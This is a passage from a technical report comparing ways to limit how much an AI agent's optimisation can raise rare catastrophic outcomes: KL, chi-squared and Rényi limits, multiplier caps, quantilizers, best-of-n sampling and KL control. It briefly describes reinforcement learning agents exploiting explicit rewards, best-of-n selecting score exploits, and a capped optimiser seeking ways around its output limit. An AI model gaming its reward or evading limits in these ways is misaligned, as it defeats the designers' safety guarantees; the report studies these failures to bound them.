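In the example, careful plans are never catastrophic, so always choosing the careful plan is safer than conditioning on success. A designer with good reason to believe that careful plans are safe should prefer to always choose them. If that belief is wrong and some careful plans do hidden harm, this policy makes those plans 66.7 times as likely as they are under the base policy, compared with 50 times under the conditioned policy. The worst-case argument supports the conditioned policy only when designers have no further information about which successes are safe.

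For a target below 1, the smallest possible worst-case multiplier is p/q, by the same reasoning. The mixture attains it, but so do some other policies, because capping the multiplier at p/q fixes the proportions among successes but leaves some freedom among failures. At a target of 0.9, the assistant could make catastrophic failures and all the successes 45 times as likely and still stay within the cap, and the risk of catastrophe would then be exactly 0.0045.

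### Why a limit on KL divergence gives less protection

The conditioned policy has a KL divergence of 3.91 nats from the assistant's base policy. Another policy with the same divergence can be far more dangerous. Suppose that a policy raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.0001 to one half and otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions. Its divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9999) = 4.26 − 0.35 = 3.91 nats.

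This policy makes catastrophe 5,000 times as likely and succeeds in only about 26% of runs. It could result from training that limits KL divergence to 3.91 nats but rewards something other than success.

Requiring success as well rules out that policy, since only the conditioned policy always succeeds at 3.91 nats. But loosening the limit slightly, to 4.01 nats, allows a much higher risk. A policy that always succeeds can then differ from the conditioned policy by 0.1 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of catastrophic success from 0.25% to 4.9%, nearly ten times the c/q bound.

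KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier over a policy's runs, so a low divergence doesn't rule out a high multiplier on some of them. Every run of the conditioned policy has a multiplier of 50, so its divergence is ln 50. The dangerous policy has the same divergence, but half of its runs have a multiplier of 5,000 and the other half a multiplier of about 0.5. The largest multiplier of a policy with divergence D is at least e^D, because an average can't exceed the largest value. It equals e^D only when the policy is the base policy conditioned on some event.

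*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) makes the missing condition explicit. It bounds how much likelier any event can become under a generative model than under a safe reference model. The bound multiplies the event's reference probability by roughly the exponential of the divergence, then adds the probability that the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two models is far from its average. For the success-conditioned policy, this logarithm is the same on every run, so the added term is zero and the multiplier is 1/q. For the dangerous policy, the logarithm is far from its average on every run.

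A KL limit must be extremely tight to keep very unlikely outcomes very unlikely. Even a limit of 0.1 nats allows an event's probability to rise from one in a million under the base policy to 1.2%. Unless the limit is that tight, Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely under the base policy.

A KL limit tight enough to match the c/q bound would make the assistant rarely succeed. To keep the probability of every event with a base rate of 0.0001 at or below 0.005, the limit must be about 0.015 nats. No policy within that limit succeeds more than 4.8% of the time, while the conditioned policy gives the same protection and always succeeds.

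*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) finds a similar dependence on base probability. It studies agents that must perform well even if their model of the environment is somewhat wrong. In one of its bounds, an outcome's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1 + √(D/2)/b, where D is the maximum KL divergence allowed and b is the outcome's base probability. This factor grows without limit as b approaches zero, so the bound is weakest for the rarest outcomes.

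### Rare actions under different limits

Russo proves in Lemma 4.6 how quickly this protection weakens. The base policy takes one rare action with probability δ and divides the remaining probability equally among several common actions. A new policy may diverge from it by a fixed amount ε. The lemma gives the highest probability the new policy can assign to the rare action as δ becomes very small.

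If we merge all the common actions into one outcome, the KL limit applies to the two-term formula given earlier, with δ in place of q and p as the new probability of the rare action.

As δ shrinks, p must tend to zero, because the first term, p log(p/δ), would grow without limit if p stayed above a fixed level. The second term then becomes negligible and the first is approximately p log(1/δ). Setting this equal to ε gives p ≈ ε/log(1/δ), which falls very slowly as δ shrinks.

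With a chi-squared limit, the rare action alone contributes (p − δ)²/δ to the divergence. This must be at most ε, so p is at most δ + √(εδ), which is of order √δ. If designers instead cap the multiplier at M, then p is at most Mδ, which is proportional to δ.

The success-conditioned policy for the assistant has a KL divergence of 3.91 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 49 and a largest multiplier of 50. The next table shows how likely a rare event could become when each of these values is used separately as a limit.

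| Base probability | KL at most 3.91 nats | Chi-squared at most 49 | Multiplier at most 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 thousand | 50% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 33% | 0.70% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 24% | 0.07% | 0.00005% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 16% | 0.0007% | 0.000000005% |

Between the first row and the last, the event becomes 100 million times rarer under the base policy, but its highest possible probability under the KL limit falls only by a factor of about three. Russo uses the lemma to argue that a chi-squared limit is much more cautious than a KL limit, and the table supports this. Even so, a chi-squared limit of 49 allows the one-in-10,000 catastrophe to happen 7% of the time, which is 14 times the c/q bound.

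Rényi divergences fill in the cases between these limits. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that bounding the probability of a rare event takes control over all the moments of the log multiplier, whereas KL divergence controls only its mean. For a single event A and an order α above 1, their main inequality becomes

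P(A) ≤ (exp(D_α(P‖P0)) × P0(A))^((α − 1)/α).

Suppose a policy's Rényi divergence from the base policy at order α is at most ln 50. At order 2, the inequality limits the assistant's probability of catastrophe to 7.1%. The limit is 0.85% at order 10 and 0.5%, or c/q, at infinite order. As the order falls towards 1, where Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, the exponent in the inequality tends to zero and the limit tends to 100%. The conditioned policy has a divergence of ln 50 at every order, so its probability of catastrophe is at most 0.5%.

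Birrell and colleagues consider a cap on the multiplier too restrictive for many of their problems. In one, they fit a model to the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries and ask how wrong it might be about early failures, for which there is little data. They can't assume that the true failure rate is within some fixed multiple of the model's. Policy designers, by contrast, choose the new distribution, so they can make it respect a cap.

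The difference between these limits is greatest when harm has no upper bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed quantities, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can make the average of such a quantity arbitrarily large while its KL divergence from the base policy stays arbitrarily small. They mainly study errors in reward, but the theorem applies equally to harm.

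Suppose harm exceeds t in a fraction 1/t² of base-policy runs, for every t above 1, so that the average harm is 2. A new policy could raise the probability that harm exceeds one million from one in a trillion under the base policy to one in 10,000. This would raise the average harm to about 202, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.0017 nats. Conditioning the base policy on passing a test that half of all runs pass gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, about 400 times as much, but can at most double the average harm, to 4.

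KL limits work in some cases. Kwa and colleagues also show that if a quantity has light tails, limiting the divergence limits its average. Making an output much more likely also takes a large divergence if the base policy would practically never produce it. In one experiment, they searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the language model Llama 2-chat, so producing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. However, a catastrophe that many different texts could cause may be far more likely under the base policy than any one of those texts.

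Some other limits do not bound the multiplier. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with two actions, one of which the base policy never takes. If the total variation distance is limited to d, the new policy can take that action with probability up to d. If the swapped divergence D(P0‖P) is limited to d, it can take the action with probability up to 1 − e^(−d). The paper gives e^(−d), which is the probability of the other action. The multiplier can be infinite in both cases because the base policy gives the action zero probability.

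### Capping the multiplier directly

Designers who want this kind of protection can cap the multiplier, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Policy Control* for an agent with a safe policy and a second policy that performs better but may be unsafe. They cap the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the safe policy, and use rejection sampling to produce actions that respect the cap. A looser cap brings the agent closer to the second policy.

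Prinster and colleagues object that most methods make users set a limit on divergence when users care about risk. A cap on the multiplier is easier to translate into risk, because a cap of M keeps average harm, on any non-negative measure, to at most M times its average under the safe policy. Their method sets the cap from data. It reweights harms observed under the safe policy to estimate the risk at each cap, then starts with cautious caps and loosens them as long as the estimate, with a safety margin, stays within the user's tolerance. This can allow a looser cap than the worst case would, but users must be able to measure the harm, which the c/q bound doesn't require.

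Capping the multiplier also limits success. If no event may become more than ten times as likely, the assistant can succeed at most 20% of the time, and its risk of catastrophe is at most 0.1%. The mixture with a target of 0.2 reaches that 20%, so for this goal capping the multiplier is another way of setting a success target.

A cap on each step lets the probability of catastrophe rise further over a long run than the same cap on the whole run. Cloete and colleagues cap the multiplier of each action at some number α, so over a run of T steps, the probability of violating a safety requirement can rise by a factor of up to α^T. With a cap of 1.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 13,800, which makes the bound useless for an event with a base rate of 0.0001. Keeping the factor for the whole run at 50 would require a cap of about 1.04 on each step. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that their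 bound is very conservative for long runs.

The conditioned policy can change one step a lot and leave the others unchanged. Suppose success in a 100-step run depends on a single choice, which the base policy gets right 2% of the time. Conditioning makes the right choice 50 times as likely and doesn't change the other 99 steps, so no event becomes more than 50 times as likely. With a per-step cap of 1.04, the success rate would barely rise in this case. The advantage of the per-step method is that its bound holds in random environments, even if the designers know nothing about how those environments behave.

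### Catastrophes that designers can recognise

The c/q bound matters most for catastrophes that nobody can specify. If designers can recognise a catastrophe, they can condition on "S and not C" instead of S alone, and the policy then never causes it. The extra KL divergence is −log(1 − P0(C | S)), which for the assistant is the 0.003 nats mentioned earlier.

The largest multiplier rises only from 50 to 50.1, so the bound on any other catastrophe, which the designers have not recognised, hardly changes.

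An imperfect detector also helps. Suppose it catches 90% of the assistant's catastrophic successes and wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless ones. Conditioning on both success and the detector's approval lowers the risk of catastrophe from 0.25% to 0.025% and adds 0.012 nats to the KL divergence.

Excluding catastrophic successes requires a much larger change to the policy when they make up most of its successes. If 99% of the assistant's successes were catastrophic, excluding them would add 4.6 nats to the KL divergence and raise the largest probability multiplier from 50 to 5,000. The assistant would then rely on the remaining 1% of its former successes, and any unrecognised harm among them would become 100 times as likely as under the original success test. If every success were catastrophic, no policy with a finite divergence from the base policy could succeed safely.

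## Quantilizers and sampling until success

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction f in proportion to their base probabilities. Taylor calls this fraction q, but this report uses q for the base success rate. The fraction is a share of base probability, not of the number of actions, so a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the best actions that together make up 10% of the base policy's probability. If the agent can choose its whole trajectory, each trajectory counts as one action.

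Every action above the cutoff gets 1/f times its base probability, and every action below it gets zero. If several actions tie at the cutoff, the top fraction f may include only part of their combined probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides that part among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, whereas Carey lets the designer rank tied actions in any order. The choice matters a lot when utility has only two values, because then almost all actions are tied with others.

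### Why the top fraction is the best choice

Suppose designers don't know which trajectories are harmful, but want average harm to be at most 1/f times its average under the base policy. To be safe, they require this for every non-negative harm function k:

Σ P(x) k(x) ≤ (1/f) × Σ P0(x) k(x).

Taylor proved that the f-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy that meets this requirement.

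If the harm function k equals 1 on a single trajectory x and 0 on all others, the requirement becomes P(x) ≤ P0(x)/f. Since x can be any trajectory, no trajectory's multiplier can exceed 1/f. Conversely, if this inequality holds for every trajectory, multiplying both sides by k(x) and summing over x gives the original requirement. Limiting every possible harm is therefore equivalent to capping the multiplier at 1/f.

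The second step is to find the best policy under the cap. If a policy gives probability to one trajectory while a better one is below its cap, moving probability to the better one raises expected utility. So the best policy fills trajectories up to their caps, from best to worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. At that point the filled trajectories have a total base probability of f.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive the same policy in a different way. They maximise expected reward minus a penalty on any probability above M times its base value. They set the penalty rate equal to the largest possible reward, so exceeding this cap never increases the objective. The solution is the base distribution conditioned on a reward in the top 1/M, which is a quantilizer with f = 1/M.

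### When utility is success or failure

Suppose every success has a utility of 1 and every failure has a utility of 0. If f equals the base success rate q, the top fraction consists of exactly the successful trajectories, and each becomes 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer is then the success-conditioned distribution.

If f is larger than q, successes make up q/f of the new distribution, and failures make up the rest in their base proportions. This mixture has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy for a success target of p = q/f.

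If f is smaller than q, all successes tie at the cutoff. Dividing the probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities gives the success-conditioned distribution again, so lowering f below q changes nothing. Breaking the ties by an arbitrary order could be far worse. With f = 0.0005, an order that happened to put the assistant's catastrophic successes first would make them 10% of its runs instead of 0.25%.

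A finer utility scale can produce that order by design. Suppose the designers also reward speed, and catastrophic means succeed fastest, followed by hurried and then careful ones. The table compares this utility with a plain success-or-failure utility.

| Fraction f | Cap on multiplier | Success rate | Catastrophe, success-or-failure utility | Catastrophe, speed also rewarded |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
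| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 40% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 100% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.25% | 5% |

Once success is certain, a smaller fraction gains nothing but speed, and the assistant pays for the speed in risk.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the performance

A designer can fix the multiplier by setting f and accept the resulting performance, or fix the performance by setting a success target p and accept a multiplier of p/q. The two settings are interchangeable for a single task with a known success rate, but they are not equivalent when tasks vary in difficulty.

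Suppose the assistant moves to a harder task, where the base policy succeeds in only 0.2% of runs. A 0.02-quantilizer keeps its cap of 50 and succeeds 10% of the time. A policy that guarantees success raises its multiplier to 500, and with the same base catastrophe rate, the bound on the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.5% to 5%. Designers will notice that the quantilizer has started to fail, but they may miss the guaranteed policy's added risk because it succeeds as reliably as before. A fixed cap on the multiplier therefore seems the better default for an agent that faces many kinds of task. The cap adds no risk on easy tasks, because with a success-or-failure utility, the 0.02-quantilizer uses a multiplier of only 2 when the base policy succeeds half the time.

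One proposed variant of the quantilizer samples from all actions whose utility is within some percentage of the maximum. This guarantees a minimum level of performance, but it can raise the multiplier without limit if only very rare actions come near the maximum. The usual version bounds the multiplier instead, but it may admit many mediocre actions if the fraction is large.

Quantilization is also a form of satisficing, which means choosing an action that is good enough instead of the best. A standard objection to satisficing is that building a maximiser and handing it the task is often good enough. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) replies that a quantilizer avoids this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. The same reply applies to the success-conditioned policy, which delegates at most 1/q times as often as the base policy.

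### Drawing until the first success

The agent can sample from the success-conditioned distribution without computing it. It draws trajectories from the base policy, tests each one and returns the first success. To return a successful trajectory x on draw i, it must fail i − 1 times and then draw x, which has probability (1 − q)^(i − 1) × P0(x). Summing over all i gives P0(x)/q, which equals P0(x | S). This procedure is the simplest case of rejection sampling.

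The number of draws averages 1/q, or 50 for the assistant. Half the time 35 draws are enough, but about one time in 100 the assistant needs more than 228.

The method assumes that a failed draw has no consequences, which is true when a language model writes and discards drafts or a planner uses a reliable simulator. If each draw is an attempt in the real world, the failures happen too, including the catastrophic ones. The assistant would then cause one catastrophe for every 200 successes, the same rate as the base policy, instead of one for every 400.

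### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws a fixed number of candidates and returns the one with the highest score. If the score only records success or failure, the method succeeds whenever at least one candidate does, so its success rate is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For the assistant, 50 draws give a 64% success rate, and reaching 99% takes 228 draws.

Best-of-n sampling makes no event more than n times as likely, because the agent can only return a trajectory it has drawn, and the probability of drawing that trajectory at least once in n tries is at most n times its base probability. With success-or-failure scores, the multiplier is often well below n. The agent returns a failure only when every draw fails. If it breaks ties at random, successes keep their base proportions relative to one another, and so do failures, so best-of-n is the smallest-change mixture for its success rate. At n = 50,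 it makes the assistant's successes 31.8 times as likely and gives a 0.16% risk of catastrophe.

An assistant that stops at its first success or after 50 failures produces the same distribution with an average of 31.8 draws instead of 50.

Researchers often calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound. In their example, where a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the assistant at n = 50, the formula gives 2.93 nats, but the true divergence is 1.84. As n grows, the true divergence rises toward a limit of 3.91 nats, the divergence of the success-conditioned policy.

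The formula is close to correct when scores are fine-grained and each output is rare. The multiplier of the best outputs then approaches n, and it keeps rising with every extra draw. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. If the assistant's score rewards speed as before, best-of-n selects a catastrophic success whenever the candidates include one. The risk of catastrophe is 0.25% at n = 50, 4.9% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 20,000. With a 0.02-quantilizer and the same score, the risk would stay at 0.25%.

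Sriraman and Block show how to get the quantilizer's behaviour from a batch of samples. The agent draws N candidates and returns one at random from the N/M highest-scoring ones. With M = 50 and N = 1,000, it picks at random from the best 20. No output becomes more than M times as likely as under the base policy, however large N is, so drawing more candidates makes the sampling more accurate without raising this cap. The quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-n at the same cap. When no two outputs have the same score, a 0.02-quantilizer outscores a random output of the base policy 99% of the time, compared with 98% for best-of-50.

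Errors in the score make the growing multiplier of best-of-n a practical problem. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with a better policy whose largest multiplier is C. The paper's bound on how far best-of-n falls short has two terms. One shrinks like exp(−n/C), because more draws make a good candidate more likely. The other grows like √n times the scoring model's typical error, because more draws turn up more outputs whose scores are too high. If the better policy is the success-conditioned one, C is 1/q, and at n = 50 exp(−n/C) is 37%, close to the assistant's actual 36% chance of drawing no success. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose at first and then fell as n increased.

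*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that larger values of n also favour candidates with overly optimistic predicted scores in models that control robots from images and instructions. The paper also tests a softer rule that picks high-scoring candidates more often but not always. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings at n = 75 added about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. Softening helped a little, but how much it helped and which setting was best depended on the kind of scoring error, which a designer may not know in advance.

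### Repeated decisions

The cap of 1/f applies to one decision, so an agent that quantilizes many decisions separately can exceed it by a wide margin. Taylor shows this with two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base policy names numbers uniformly at random. A 0.125-quantilizer that treats each game separately always names numbers above 0.875, while one that treats both games as a single decision samples from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

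Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base policy causes harm one time in 64. The agent that decides separately causes it every time, which is 64 times the base rate, and the agent that decides jointly causes it one time in eight, or 8 times the base rate. Deciding separately earns a higher average total, 1.875 against 1.67, because its cap is looser. A joint quantilizer with a cap of 64 would average 1.88.

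Guaranteed success leaves no such choice, because conditioning on success at two independent tasks separately or together gives the same policy. If each task has a base success rate of 0.02, the multiplier is 2,500. Capping the multiplier at 50 for the pair would give up the guarantee. The assistant would then succeed at both tasks only 2% of the time and at exactly one the other 98%.

How much this matters depends on how harm arises. If total harm is the sum of the harm done in each task, quantilizing each task separately multiplies the expected total by at most 1/f, however many tasks there are. But the chance of at least one catastrophe still grows with the number of tasks. At a 0.25% risk per task, the assistant has a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe over 100 tasks, compared with 1% for the base policy.

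Decisions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In Taylor's second example, an agent buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base policy chooses between them with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. An agent could time its trades to spell out a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base policy, so a designer who assumed that harm adds up across trades would conclude that the agent was at most twice as harmful. But the whole sequence could be up to 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the base policy. Taylor does not expect separate quantilization to produce such a sequence, since it ranks each trade by its own utility, but a designer who relied on the assumption about harm would approve an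 agent that did.

Designers face a milder form of this choice with language models. Blockwise best-of-n draws several candidates for each block of text, keeps the best and moves on to the next block. Beirami and colleagues note that it generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates. But the caps multiply across blocks, so choosing among five candidates for each of ten blocks can make some texts almost 10 million times as likely as under the base model.

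Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, extended quantilization to settings where each action affects the state that the agent faces next. Kosoy assumes that harm depends on which states the agent visits and adds up over time, with later harm counting for less. The designers know the average harm under the base policy but not which states cause it. The best policy then maximises

average reward − η × (largest ratio of new to base visit frequency),

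where η sets how much weight harm receives, and the ratio compares how often the two policies visit each state. The multiplier therefore reappears, but for states instead of whole trajectories. This policy never needs to remember past states, and if the discount rate is constant it doesn't need to know the time either. A computer can find the policy's value in an amount of time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. There is usually no simple "top fraction" to sample from, because the agent can't choose its visit frequencies freely.

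Kosoy's assumption rules out the share trader's program if the state describes only the market. Adding the file's contents to the state would bring the program within the limit, but there would then be about 2^1,000,000 possible states.

### When quantilization helps

Carey asks when a quantilizer gives a better guarantee than either imitating the demonstrations or maximising the explicit reward. The answer depends on what the implicit reward could be, given that it averages at least −k over the demonstrations.

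| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but could be arbitrarily bad | A quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but could be arbitrarily good | Imitation or maximisation, depending on the numbers |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation |

The first row covers designers who worry about hidden harm and expect no hidden benefit. If the upper limit is zero, an f-quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/f. Moving from imitation to a 0.1-quantilizer therefore raises the possible loss from k to 10k. This improves the guarantee only if the expected explicit reward rises by more than 9k, so imitation is better when every action has roughly the same explicit reward.

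In the second row, maximising can lose only a limited amount, so there is less reason to stay close to the demonstrations. In the third row, any departure from the demonstrations could make some hidden harm more common and some hidden benefit rarer. Taylor raised this possibility for ordinary human actions, whose distant consequences might include very large harms and benefits that roughly cancel out.

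Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks, each with an explicit reward that differed from true performance.

| Task | Explicit reward | True performance | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

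People produced the demonstrations by playing. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by explicit reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. The results cover fractions of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the explicit reward.

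The reinforcement learning agents exploited the explicit reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers outperformed these agents in every task but did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, but quantilizers with larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. Carey therefore overstates the results in the abstract by saying that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

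The theory also failed to predict where quantilization would do best. The guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because only its implicit reward has an upper limit. One likely reason for this failure is a shortage of data. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on so few examples may be a poor copy of the quantilizer in the theorem, and its multipliers may exceed the cap. The experiments give good evidence that staying near demonstrations prevents some kinds of cheating, but much weaker evidence that selecting among the demonstrations improves on copying them all.

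### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimiser?

One critic argues that an f-quantilizer is equivalent, up to a few bits, to a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to log2(1/f) bits. In a fixed list of strategies sampled from the base distribution, about one in every 1/f is in the top fraction, so roughly log2(1/f) bits are enough to specify the position of a good one. An optimiser that can output that many bits will therefore do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, a strategy that takes n bits to specify has a base probability of around 2^(−n), and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller fraction will do as well as the optimiser. The critic concludes that quantilizers fail, because AI safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI system's outputs and found it unsatisfactory.

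The arithmetic is right, and it matches the earlier result that guaranteeing success takes log2(1/q) bits of selection, but the conclusion doesn't follow because it ignores the base distribution. One reply gives the example of a humanoid robot that makes coffee. If the base distribution is random motor commands, almost every sample leaves the robot twitching on the floor, and finding anything useful takes many bits. If the base distribution is people steering the robot with a joystick, who succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer needs only two bits. Using those bits to choose among human attempts at making coffee is much safer than using optimisation to compose motor commands from scratch. With a freshly drawn list, the two-bit optimiser is best-of-4, so no event becomes more than four times as likely as under the base distribution.

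The same reply adds that two systems with equivalent outputs may work very differently inside. A system that draws four samples and compares them does no other search, but a powerful optimiser confined to two bits of output might look for ways around the limit, for example by disturbing the computer's memory hardware.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers the natural way to build a quantilizer, which is to train a generative model on human behaviour, draw about 1/f samples and keep the best. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples, so 20 bits would take about a million. Jermyn argues that spending the same money on a larger model and longer training would probably gain more capability, and that whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the generative model also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replies that quantilizers should be compared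 with systems that optimise without any trusted distribution, since nobody expects a quantilizer to be safer than the model it samples from. The commenter also suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid the repeated sampling.

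## KL control and conditioning one step at a time

An agent that draws whole trajectories until one succeeds must be able to discard the failures. An agent that acts in real time can't do that, so it needs a rule for each step that makes the finished run a draw from the success-conditioned distribution. Bayes' rule supplies one. Let z(s) be the probability that the base policy goes on to succeed from state s, and let p0(s' | s) be the probability that the next state is s' under the base policy. On successful runs, the probability of moving from s to s' is

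p0(s' | s) × z(s') / z(s).

Suppose the assistant opens its answer in one of two equally likely ways. It succeeds 3.5% of the time after the first opening and 0.5% after the second, which averages to its base success rate of 2%. The rule gives the first opening a probability of 0.5 × 0.035/0.02, or 87.5%. The assistant still uses the second opening one time in eight, because one in eight of the base policy's successes begins that way. It then applies the rule again at the next step.

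Researchers in control theory, which studies how to steer systems that change over time, arrived at the same rule from a different problem. They wanted to steer a noisy system with the least control effort, which they measured by KL divergence. This approach is called KL control.

### Paying to change the odds

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) starts with a system that moves at random between states. Its passive dynamics, p0(s' | s), are the probabilities of each move without control. The controller chooses new probabilities u(s' | s) for the next state directly, rather than picking from a list of actions. At every step, it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of u from p0 plus a term ℓ(s) for being in state s.

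Todorov interprets the divergence as an average price. Before each move, the controller sets a price of log(u/p0) for every possible next state, and after the move it pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely, so it receives money when one of the latter occurs.

The controller can't give any probability to a move that never happens under the passive dynamics. Todorov (2009) points out in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* that this stops it from jumping straight to the goal. The paper gives the example of a fair coin with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The optimal policy gives heads a probability of 27%, for a total cost of 0.38. Avoiding heads altogether would have a total cost of ln 2, or 0.69. If heads had an infinite cost, the optimal policy would always give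 tails, which is the same as conditioning the coin on tails.

### The desirability recursion

The cost-to-go, v(s), is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the cost of the next step and the cost of everything after it:

v(s) = min over u of { ℓ(s) + Σ u(s' | s) [ log( u(s' | s)/p0(s' | s) ) + v(s') ] }.

Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is high when the remaining cost is low. (With the right costs, this z turns out to be the probability of success used above.) Substituting −log z(s') for v(s') turns the square bracket into

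log( u(s' | s) / (p0(s' | s) z(s')) ).

The products p0(s' | s) z(s') don't usually add up to 1. Let G(s) be their sum over all next states. Dividing each product by G(s) gives a probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes

ℓ(s) + D( u ‖ p0 z/G ) − log G(s).

Only the middle term depends on u. It is a KL divergence, so it is smallest when the two distributions are the same, which gives the optimal transition probabilities:

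u(s' | s) = p0(s' | s) z(s') / G(s).

The remaining terms give v(s) = ℓ(s) − log G(s), or equivalently

z(s) = exp(−ℓ(s)) × Σ p0(s' | s) z(s').

The equation no longer contains a minimisation and is linear in z. Policy iteration, a standard method, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it until the policy stops changing. Todorov's method solves one set of linear equations, which takes about half the work of one such round. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, it found the lengths of the shortest paths to a chosen router about five times as fast as dynamic programming.

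### Success and failure as final costs

To express guaranteed success in this framework, let the running cost ℓ be zero, and let the final cost be zero for success and infinite for failure. Then z is 1 in successful final states and 0 in failed ones. In every other state, the recursion becomes

z(s) = Σ p0(s' | s) z(s').

The probability of success under the passive dynamics satisfies the same equation as z, because the chance of success now is the average of the chances after the next move. It also has the same final values. Rutgers University's *The Doob-h transform* notes that the equation has only one solution when there are finitely many states and success is reachable from every state where the run continues. So z(s) is the passive probability of success from s, and the optimal cost from the start is log(1/q).

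G(s) now equals z(s), so the optimal transition probability is p0(s' | s) z(s')/z(s), the same result we got from Bayes' rule. Probability theorists call this formula Doob's h-transform and write h for z. It is named after J. L. Doob, who studied conditioned random motion in *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions* (1957).

The rule depends only on the current state, so that state must contain everything that affects the chance of success. If the agent has a deadline, for example, the state must include the time. Bloemendal (2010), in *Doob's h-transform*, calls this the "space-time trick". A language model's state needs no such addition because it already contains everything the model has written.

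### A random walk that must reach 10

A walker on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 starts at 1 and moves up or down by one with equal probability. Reaching 10 is success and reaching 0 is failure. Let z(x) be the probability of success from position x. Between the endpoints, z(x) is the average of z(x − 1) and z(x + 1), so it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and z(x) = x/10. The walker therefore succeeds one time in ten, and the smallest KL divergence from the base policy that guarantees success is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

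The conditioned walker moves up from position x with probability

(1/2) × z(x + 1)/z(x) = (x + 1)/(2x).

At position 1 the walker always moves up, because a step down would end the run in failure. This upward bias weakens as the walker gets farther from 0.

| Position | Chance of moving up | Average number of visits | Cost per visit (nats) | Total cost (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 | 0.693 | 1.248 |
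| 2 | 75% | 3.2 | 0.131 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 4.2 | 0.057 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 4.8 | 0.032 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 60% | 5.0 | 0.020 | 0.101 |
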